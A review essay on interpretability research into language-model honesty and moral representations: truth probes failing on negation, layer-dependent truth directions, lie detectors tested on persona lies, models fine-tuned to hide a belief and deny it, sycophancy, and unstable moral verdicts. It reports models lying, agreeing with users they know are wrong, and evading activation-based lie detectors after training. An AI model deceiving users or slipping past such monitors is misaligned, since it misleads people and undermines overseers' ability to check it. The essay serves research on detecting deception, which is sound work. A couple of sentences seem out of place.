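Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, adopt a common definition of lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so researchers need a substitute. For example, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise answers correctly. Models can also deceive without lying. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach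 to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false, which even a perfect detector of false statements would miss.

Most studies of truth directions have the model read statements written by researchers, and test whether its activations reflect each statement's truth. The model asserts nothing in these tests, so they can't show whether it is honest.

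### Probes that got negation backwards

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gave early evidence that truth probes can fail on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a method by Azaria and Mitchell, who had trained small neural networks to predict from a model's activations whether a statement is true. They trained their probes on activations from LLaMA 30B, using statements about six topics, such as animals and cities. Almost none of these statements contained a negation. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate on new statements about scientific facts, depending on the layer, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions of those statements.

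About half of the statements were true, so guessing would have scored 50%. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific facts and negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not in general.

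Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an account of that feature. They modelled the activation for a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the polarity-sensitive direction.

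The product τp is 1 whenever the sentence would be true with any "not" removed. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both have τp = 1, although only the first is true. So t_P reflects whether Paris is in France, and t_G reflects whether the sentence as written is true.

In affirmative sentences τ and τp are always equal, so a probe trained only on those can't separate the two directions and finds a mixture, t_G + t_P. If the directions are perpendicular, a true negated statement then gets a score of

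(t_G − t_P) · (t_G + t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²,

and a false one gets the same score with the opposite sign. With lengths of 2 for t_G and 1 for t_P, true negated statements score 3 and false ones −3, so the probe still works. With equal lengths, both score 0 and the probe can't tell them apart. With lengths of 1 and 2, true ones score −3 and the probe ranks every pair backwards.

Bürger and colleagues found both directions in layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, and the same structure in Gemma 7B and Llama 2 13B. Projections onto t_G classified affirmative and negated statements accurately, even on topics that weren't used to estimate t_G. A detector built on this idea was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on lies that models produced. On this account, the earlier probes failed because their training data contained too few negations, not because the models misrepresented negated facts.

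### Which models pass the negation test

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute more of the failure to the models. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on negated versions of the same statements. The probes succeeded on no topics in Llama 2 7B, four each in Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, and five in Llama 3.1 70B. Results were the same for the base and chat versions, except that the probes succeeded on all six topics in the instruction-tuned 70B model. The kind of probe made little difference in the stronger models, so Bao and colleagues concluded that a consistent truth direction comes with greater capability.

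The study counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient standard. It also compared the directions with models' general ability, not with how often each model lies or gets negated questions wrong. A weak model may well have a less consistent truth direction because it understands "not" less well, which would be a problem of competence rather than honesty.

In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on single statements also worked on pairs joined by "and", and somewhat less well on pairs joined by "or" for three of the topics. They also worked on question answering. The model answered each of a set of trivia questions 20 times, and 55% of its answers were correct. Of the 80% that a probe classified as true, 64% were correct. The probe is therefore useful for filtering out mistakes, but it doesn't identify lies.

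Bao and colleagues examined each model at only one layer, the one that best separated true from false statements. In Llama 2 7B this was clear for only one topic in six. The model's complete failure could therefore be partly due to the choice of layer.

### One model at three layers

The choice of layer matters a great deal. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate linear probe at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models. They built a series of tasks in which each group of statements takes more steps to check than the last.

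| Group | What a statement requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | one fact | Paris is in France |
| Retrieval | one fact and a negation | Paris is not in Australia |
| Retrieval | two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| Counting | checking two cities | exactly two of Paris and Marseille are in France |
| Counting | counting among five cities | exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany |
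| Counting | two counts among six cities | two of six listed cities are in Germany and one is in Greece |
| Arithmetic | one, two or three operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |

The main results are for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on simple affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they scored nearly every true statement below the false ones. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers handled negation well.

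To find out why, Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in activations lies along each of the two directions from Bürger and colleagues. Variation along a direction grows with the square of the direction's length, so the formula above gives a rough prediction of these amounts for each layer.

| Layer | Share along t_G | Share along t_P | Expected result on negated statements |
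|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 | reversed |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | near chance |
| 16 | larger | smaller | correct |

An auditor examining layer 7 would conclude that the model reverses true and false whenever a sentence contains "not". At layer 12, the auditor would find two equally important directions, as Bürger and colleagues did. A few layers later, a single direction separates true from false in sentences with and without "not". The inconsistency seems to arise partway through the calculation, when the model has retrieved the fact about Paris but not yet applied the "not". It can't be a sign of too little training, because all these layers belong to the same model and share its training history.

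This may also explain some of the failures Bao and colleagues reported for Llama 3.1 8B. They used layers 12 and 13, close to the layer where the balance shifts. If the shift comes slightly later for some topics than for others, a model with no lasting defect would pass on some topics and fail on the rest. Harm directions also depended on how they were measured.

### Counting and arithmetic

The negation problem disappears in later layers, but the problem with harder tasks doesn't. At layer 25, the probe trained on simple facts still worked on negations, pairs of facts and lists of two cities. Poulis and colleagues suspect that the model treats a two-city list as two separate facts, without counting. That shortcut doesn't work with three cities, and the AUROC of even a probe trained on the same task dropped from about 1.0 to about 0.8. Longer lists reduced it only slightly further, which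 suggests that the difficulty comes more from having to count than from the length of the list.

A probe trained on lists of five cities had an AUROC of 0.82 on new lists of five, but one trained on lists of two had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the same lists of five. So the activations contained some information about whether a count was right, but mostly along a different direction from the one for simpler statements.

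Arithmetic followed the same pattern. A probe trained on sums with one operation transferred well to the retrieval tasks, with an average AUROC of 0.96, but much less well to sums with two operations, and worse still to sums with three. Training on two operations still left the AUROC on three below 0.65. The direction also accounted for less of the variation between activations on harder tasks, falling from 17% for single facts to about 1% for lists of five cities and 0.5% for three-step sums.

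This may be because a model of this size often hasn't worked out the sum by the time it reaches the final full stop. That is a simpler explanation than the one a developer might infer, that the model is less committed to the truth about sums than about cities. If the model hasn't worked out whether (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) is 13, a wrong answer is a mistake, and more honesty training wouldn't correct it. Poulis and colleagues didn't analyse the models' answers, so their results can't show whether the weak directions coincide with errors. The harder statements were also longer, which they note may account for part of the effect.

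### Asking the model for a verdict

In the experiments so far, the model only read a statement. Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before the statement and the cue "Answer:" after it. For the retrieval tasks, the truth directions found with these instructions were almost perpendicular to the original ones through much of the network, and probes trained on plain statements sometimes failed on the same statements in the new format. But the instructions helped probes trained on sums with two operations transfer to the retrieval tasks. These probes reached an average AUROC of 0.96, whereas they had transferred poorly without instructions.

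Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions, and replacing the final colon with a full stop changed little, but removing the word "Answer" brought the directions back close to those for plain statements. After "Answer", the model is about to say yes or no, so the probe may partly detect the coming word, much as Zhao and colleagues could detect a coming refusal just before the reply. The study doesn't test this explanation. If it is right, the question format measures something about the model's answer in addition to what the plain format measures about the statement, so the two directions could differ even in a model that always says what it represents as true.

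### Unfamiliar wording and familiar topics

None of these experiments measured training data. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, came closer by making statements look less like the text models are trained on. They added typing errors, reversed clauses as Yoda does in Star Wars, inserted negations and translated statements into French and Spanish. They then trained new probes on the altered statements, so a poor score could not be due to a probe trained only on ordinary English.

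The measure of unfamiliarity was perplexity, which is high when a model gives the words of a text low probabilities. In OLMo, perplexity was closely related to how often the phrases in a statement occurred in the training data. Across ten models and four collections of questions, the activations for true and false statements became harder to separate as the wording became less familiar. This supports a link between limited exposure during training and weak internal structure, though a typing error also makes a sentence harder to read for reasons unrelated to training.

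The results for topics fit the hypothesis less well. When the wording changed, truth remained easier to read from internal representations of statements about marketing and sociology than from those about history. The amount of pretraining text on each topic didn't explain the differences, so a developer couldn't have used document counts to find the fragile topics.

The separation also weakened on questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in the standard benchmark, so a fragile separation doesn't imply a wrong answer to the ordinary version of a question. On one collection of simple statements, Haller and colleagues compared the probes with the model's own judgment, taken from the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false", and found that the model's judgment deteriorated faster than the probes did. Behaviour and representation therefore worsened together, but the behaviour was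 judging statements correctly, and the test included no incentive to lie.

### General and specific truth directions

A model may have a general truth direction even if a direction found on one task fails to transfer to another. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have truth directions at many levels of generality, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement usually finds a mixture of them. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgments.

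Probes trained on any of the five worked well on the others. They failed on two kinds of dishonest answer, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One was sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its own answer for the user's. In the other, a prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expected false statements. But a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, so a direction that covered them all existed, and the probes trained on narrower datasets had not found it.

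Ying and colleagues also found that ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether a probe will transfer. It accounted for 56% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets. An alternative, the Mahalanobis cosine, accounted for 98%. For two probe directions a and b, it is

similarity = (a · Σb) / √((a · Σa)(b · Σb)),

where Σ is a table showing how the entries of the test activations vary together. Suppose the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their ordinary cosine is 0. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 1) / (100 + 1), or 0.98, because almost all of the variation lies along the first axis, where the two agree. An auditor using the ordinary cosine would report a complete break between two probes that classify nearly every statement alike.

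The 98% is less surprising than it looks, because the Mahalanobis cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples. If one probe was trained on the test domain and is almost always right there, the other's performance will depend largely on how closely the two agree. Training the first probe requires labelled examples from the test domain, so the measure can explain failures of transfer, but a developer can't use it to anticipate a kind of lie for which no examples exist.

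Steering along a direction that tracked truth also did not always make the model favour correct answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering along most of the specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along the general one slightly reduced it. A general direction might still be useful for monitoring, even if the model makes little use of it when generating answers.

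### Lies on instruction and in character

Tests on models' own false statements show that a probe can easily track something other than honesty. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models questions they could answer correctly, then gave them personas who would deny the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers tested whether eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception could tell the factual answers from the false ones.

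In the easy version, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by detecting the persona. In the harder version, both answers followed the same persona prompt. In a third test, the true answer broke an instruction that the false answer obeyed. For example, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to score "(13)" above "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes in Llama 3.3 70B.

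| What the probe was trained on | Own prompt | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| New probe, with forced false answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

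In the last column, the four earlier probes usually gave the higher score to the wrong answer in the correct brackets. This mistake resembles the one they made with negation. Models normally follow instructions and tell the truth at the same time, so a probe trained on such cases can learn a mixture of obedience and truthfulness, and its scores reverse when the two conflict.

Von Klinski and colleagues used a similar fix, training the new probe on simple facts plus questions where the prompt ordered the model to give the wrong answer. The probe then worked on personas that were not in its training data. The model's activations had contained a usable truth signal all along, and the apparent breaks came from what the earlier probes had learned. Other confusions may remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but had an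 AUROC of 0.17 when both answers followed the persona prompt.

It is debatable whether these answers count as lies. Von Klinski and colleagues call an answer a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. But if someone asks a model to play a flat-earther and it says the Earth is flat, it hasn't obviously deceived them. Cases where the model has a reason to hide information are a better test.

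### Models trained to keep a secret

Cooney and colleagues at the AI Security Institute built such cases, starting with prompts that gave models a reason to lie, including pressure, role-play and direct instructions. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, four lie detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

The researchers then trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to behave in a particular way and deny it. One version acted on the belief that the user was a woman. It used the feminine form when translating "I was very pleased" into French, but when asked directly, it said that it had no information about the user's gender. Its readable written reasoning contained both the belief and the intention to deny it, which is much better evidence of a lie than a wrong answer alone.

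Here the detectors did far worse. The table gives medians for two detectors that use activations. One follows a design from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and the other is Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
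|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo design | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The Apollo design's balanced accuracy was close to chance, but its AUROC was 0.75. Lies therefore still tended to score higher than honest answers, but most scores fell on the same side of the threshold for flagging deception. Harmfulness scores in less-resourced languages shifted similarly. The Apollo design's developers had earlier reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of honest ones, but Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73%.

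A language model that read the subject model's written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. This method had an advantage in the comparison because the researchers kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the subject model's belief. The method would also be less useful against a model that lies without writing down why.

These results provide little evidence about thin training, since the models lied because the researchers had trained them to, not because honesty training had missed a topic. The results do show that training can weaken the signal that probes detect. When Cooney and colleagues instead used a prompt to make a model keep the same secret about gender, the "Did you lie?" probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85. The Apollo design did badly with both the trained and the prompted secret, so its failure had more to do with the type of lie than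 with the training.

### Sycophancy and changes in geometry

If an inconsistent truth direction caused dishonesty, the two should tend to change together. Ying and colleagues found some evidence for this. Probes trained on ordinary truths detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Post-training had moved the representations of sycophantic answers further from those of other falsehoods, which Ying and colleagues suggest may explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

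The model may not have been lying in their examples. The user claimed to have a PhD or similar expertise before stating an answer, and the researchers counted it as a lie when the model switched to that answer. But a model might reasonably treat an expert's opinion as evidence. If it had come to represent the new answer as true, a truth probe would be correct not to flag that answer as a lie.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that models detect the user's error. Pandey looked for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, that respond differently to true and false claims. Many of the same heads did so whether a claim stood alone or was presented as a user's opinion. Switching off these shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads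 evidently help the model avoid agreeing with a mistaken user. But Pandey averaged the signal over prompts with right and wrong opinions, so it can't show that the model had detected the error in every case where it agreed.

Retraining reduced sycophancy but left the measured internal structure largely unchanged. Pandey trained Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B to be less sycophantic, which reduced the behaviour by 93% and 46% respectively. How well probes transferred between sycophancy and plain false statements changed by no more than 0.05 AUROC. Llama 3.3 70B was about one-tenth as sycophantic as Llama 3.1 70B but still had the shared heads. An auditor who compared only this internal structure before and after retraining would have missed a large improvement in honesty, and would presumably miss a similar decline.

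None of the studies discussed here tests whether an inconsistent truth direction predicts which new questions a model will lie about. To test this, researchers would measure the direction separately for many topics, keeping the layer and prompt format fixed, and confirm what the model represents as true about each topic. They would then give the model a reason to lie on questions not used in the measurement.

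## Moral concepts: internal structure and inconsistent judgments

A truth probe that fails on cities is easy to catch because anyone can look up whether Paris is in France, but we can rarely check moral judgments this way. People disagree about whether someone may steal medicine for a dying child, and two verdicts that look inconsistent may both be defensible because the cases differ. An auditor who finds an irregularity in how a model represents moral ideas therefore has to decide whether it is a flaw before asking whether insufficient training caused it.

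### Six moral foundations and the angles between them

Two studies of moral geometry take their categories from Moral Foundations Theory, according to which people's moral judgments draw on several distinct concerns. In one version, these are care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The first three are called individualizing because they protect individuals, and the last three binding because they hold groups together. If a model's representations followed this grouping, the directions for concerns in the same group would be more alike than those for concerns in different groups.

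*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested this on three OLMo base models. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson paired 40 sentences that involve it with neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic, averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens, and trained a linear probe on 32 of the pairs. The probe's weights gave the foundation's direction. The table shows the cosines between these directions in a middle layer of the smallest model.

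| | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Fairness | | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Liberty | | | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Loyalty | | | | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Authority | | | | | 0.30 |

The average cosine is 0.26, so the foundations have distinct directions that share a common element. Six non-moral concepts, such as tense and sentiment, had an average cosine of 0.013 in the same test. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the common element may be emotional charge rather than morality.

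The predicted split doesn't appear. In the table, the average cosine is 0.265 within the two groups and 0.260 between them. There are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect result would have had a p-value of 0.10, and the test could have missed a weak tendency. But the theory's division ranked no higher than fourth of the ten at any layer of this model.

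The directions also depend heavily on the sentences used. Reblitz-Richardson recomputed them in a model with 7 billion parameters, using published scenarios that other researchers had validated with human respondents. The cosine between the old and new directions for the same foundation was 0.07 to 0.21. Directions for different foundations within the original dataset had an average cosine of 0.41 at a nearby layer, so different foundations in that dataset were more alike, on average, than the same foundation across the two datasets. Much of the difference between the old and new directions may be noise, because each new direction came from only five scenarios.

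The study also did not identify a foundation that the models had learned less well than the rest. When Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations, no foundation's probe reliably failed before the others.

Dilemmas that set two foundations against each other had their own directions. In one dilemma, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which sets care against authority. At the best layer for each kind of dilemma, about 12% of the direction's squared length lay in the plane of its two foundations, compared with about 4% for planes of unrelated foundations. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that much of the rest represents the conflict itself, but that some reflects the dilemmas' narrative style. The directions separate dilemmas from neutral sentences, so they can't show which side the model would take.

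The study didn't measure moral verdicts. In a preliminary test, removing the direction for one moral foundation disrupted the model's continuations of text about that foundation more than its continuations of text about other foundations. However, the study didn't compare this with removing a random direction.

### Foundation directions in fourteen models

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using every foundation except liberty. They wrote or collected about 200 short scenarios for each foundation, and a similar number about breaches of mere social norms. They defined a foundation's direction as the difference between the model's mean activations on that foundation's scenarios and on the social-norm scenarios. They checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with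 the foundation had larger projections onto this direction than comparison posts.

At the best layer, this held for all 35 combinations of base model and foundation. Yu and colleagues reasonably conclude that moral structure emerges in pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson also found that the foundation directions took shape within the first 5,000 steps of pretraining.

The separation is modest, though the paper calls the foundations "highly separable". Even the strongest base model, Qwen2.5 7B, had an average AUROC of 0.66. In the typical base model, AUROC ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority. Yu and colleagues also chose the best layer using the same posts they used to calculate AUROC, and considered only layers where the labelled posts scored higher, which favours a positive result.

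One reported measure of internal inconsistency is the share of layers at which the order is reversed and the labelled posts score lower. Post-training cut this share from 33% to 4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 25% to 3% in the 70B version. Other model families changed much less, so the Llama results may not mean that more training generally makes geometry more regular. In Qwen2.5 7B, post-training made all five foundations less separable. The larger Qwen2.5 models had frequent reversals in their middle layers while the 7B model had none, so reversals aren't simply a sign of a weaker model. Some reversals may also be due to chance, because the AUROC is so close to 0.5.

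These models didn't reproduce the theory's two groups either. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models, and loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all of them. Yu and colleagues point out that the relations between foundations vary across human cultures too, so a departure from the theory's grouping isn't a defect in the model.

To test whether the directions affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the models' activations and asked the models to rate items from a moral questionnaire on a five-point scale. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the foundation rose steadily as they added more of its direction. This success rate is less surprising because they had picked the layer where the response was strongest. The effect was moderate. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the reported slope implies that adding a vector a fifth as long as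 a typical activation raises the score by about 0.3 points. Steering along the difference between the care and authority directions also shifted answers about personal values as predicted in 76% of cases, but did so for political ideology in only 4 of the 14 models.

The directions therefore influence the values a model expresses. The experiments don't show whether its verdicts are stable without steering, because Yu and colleagues didn't reword the questions or compare models that have few reversals with models that have many.

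### Moral verdicts without moral machinery

A direction for a moral concept may also have little to do with how a model reaches a verdict. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a moral standard, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and other pairs that differ in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories checked the pairs, and 227 remained.

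In each of 14 models, Liga and colleagues found ten attention heads with a large influence on moral verdicts. These heads were just as important for the other kinds of judgment tested. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other pairs about conduct, was 1.00 when the prompt included the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. Many sparse-autoencoder features that had seemed moral were mostly responding to that word.

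The models represented which kind of standard was involved. But when Liga and colleagues removed or swapped the direction for moral standards in eight smaller models, the preference for the better option in moral pairs fell by only 2% to 11% in seven of them. Irregular directions for moral categories could therefore leave most judgments unchanged. Rewriting "Is this morally wrong?" as "Is this wrong?" could also switch off a supposedly moral feature without changing the judgment.

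### Verdicts that change with wording, order and language

Behavioural tests show that models' moral verdicts are unstable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and on nearly 30,000 altered versions. DeepSeek V3 gave the same verdict every time on only 86.6% of the original stories. The more a model's verdicts varied on an original story, the more often alterations changed them, with correlations from 0.23 in GPT-4.1 to 0.49 in DeepSeek. Variation on the original stories therefore explains only 5% to 24% of the variation in how often alterations changed verdicts, so a geometric measure could be a weak predictor and still do better.

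*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found that reversing the order of the options changed a model's verdict on 14.3% of highly ambiguous dilemmas. Training the model on moral arguments that it had scored itself cut this to 6.6%. But the model still sided with whichever party told the story about as often as before (45.3% before training and 44.0% after). Adding four arbitrary examples to the untrained model's prompt reduced the order effect more than training did, to 4.3%, but this kind of sycophancy rose slightly, to 48.8%. With carefully chosen examples, the figures were 2.1% and 26.8%. A model can therefore become more consistent in one respect without becoming less sycophantic.

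Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, gave 13 models moral dilemmas in English or Chinese and separately set the language they had to reason in. The reasoning language accounted for about twice as much variance in judgments as the language of the dilemma. An auditor who examined activations only at the end of the dilemma, before any reasoning, could miss much of the reasoning language's effect.

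### Unstable reasoning and what probes can read

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, linked unstable reasoning to both susceptibility to persuasion and internal representations. They had models reason about moral scenarios in four steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories according to how much the reasoning relied on each. The highest-scoring theory changed in 55% to 58% of transitions from one step to the next. Models whose reasoning switched theories were about 1.29 times as susceptible to attempts to talk them out of their answers (p = 0.015).

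Linear probes partly predicted the mix of theories from activations. Their predictions were 17% to 22% closer to the scores than predictions based only on the step number. The probes worked best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama 3.3 70B but at layer 17 of 81 in Qwen2.5 72B.

This doesn't yet connect the geometry of internal representations to unstable verdicts, because Huang and colleagues measured switching between moral theories from the written reasoning, not from activations. The scores are also coarse. The leading theory typically received about 35 points, and an even split would give each theory 20, so small changes in scoring could alter which theory led.

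Switching between theories isn't necessarily a fault either. When Huang and colleagues made six OpenAI models keep to a single theory throughout their structured reasoning, average accuracy on the benchmarks fell from 60.8% to 53.4%.

### Two pairs of dilemmas

In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it to a track where it will kill one. In a second version, the person presses a button instead. The right verdict should be the same in both, because nothing that matters morally has changed.

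Suppose a doctor tells a patient's employer about the patient's illness. In one version the patient has given permission, and in the other the patient has refused. The two texts may differ by a single word, but the verdicts should differ.

Suppose a model approves of an action whenever the first coordinate of its activation exceeds 2. The table shows one sound and one faulty outcome for each pair.

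| Pair | Activations | Cosine | What the model approves | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever and button | (3, 0) and (3, 4) | 0.60 | both | yes |
| Lever and button | (3, 0) and (1, 0) | 1.00 | lever only | no |
| Permission and refusal | (3, 1) and (−3, 1) | −0.80 | permission only | yes |
| Permission and refusal | (3, 1) and (2.5, 1) | 1.00 | both | no |

Here the cosine is high in both failures and low in both sound cases. A model has to represent levers and buttons differently to write about them, so some difference in activations is harmless. In the last row, the fault is that the activations are too similar.

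The first coordinate predicts every verdict in this example, but it can't show which pairs of verdicts are sound. The auditor has to know beforehand that approving both actions is right in the trolley case and wrong in the doctor case.

Given that knowledge, a geometric check could help explain a failure. If the model approves of the doctor in both versions, a probe for consent could show whether it fails to represent the refusal or represents it without using it in the verdict. For the trolley, researchers could test whether the wording changes the verdict through features related to levers or buttons. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) propose this kind of test in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*. They recorded which neurons were active on trolley problems with different switching mechanisms, but they didn't intervene on those neurons, so they couldn't tell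 whether the wording influenced the verdicts.

If a model approves of the lever and condemns the button, at least one verdict is wrong, but the inconsistency doesn't show which. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) notes that paraphrases and translations don't usually specify which option a model should favour. It instead points the same cue towards each option in turn and compares how much the model's choices shift. This can reveal a bias towards one option, but not whether the bias is justified.

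### When context should matter

Many pairs are harder to classify than the trolley or the doctor. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) gives the example of smuggling illegal medicine for a stranger or for one's own child. Sauter and Schirmer modified 302 ambiguous dilemmas by making the benefits of breaking a rule explicit, describing the suffering vividly, or replacing a stranger with someone close. Across 22 models, most of these changes made breaking the rule 5 to 15 percentage points more likely.

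Human judgments offer one outside standard. Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas and found that people's judgments shifted most, by about 12 points, when the person affected was close to them. For most models, the largest shift came when the benefits were explicit. A model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas didn't necessarily respond to the changes as they did.

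But people are also swayed by things that shouldn't matter. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) notes that they often judge a bad deed less harshly if it follows a worse one. A model that matched the survey perfectly could therefore have copied people's mistakes as well as their good judgment.

Sauter and Schirmer also computed a direction for each kind of change in Llama 3.1 8B, from the difference between activations for the altered and original dilemmas. Subtracting this direction removed the shift in the model's verdicts, and adding more of it increased the shift. A developer could use this to make the verdicts for the stranger and the child agree. That would correct a fault if morality requires impartiality, but it would introduce one if parents owe their children more than they owe strangers.
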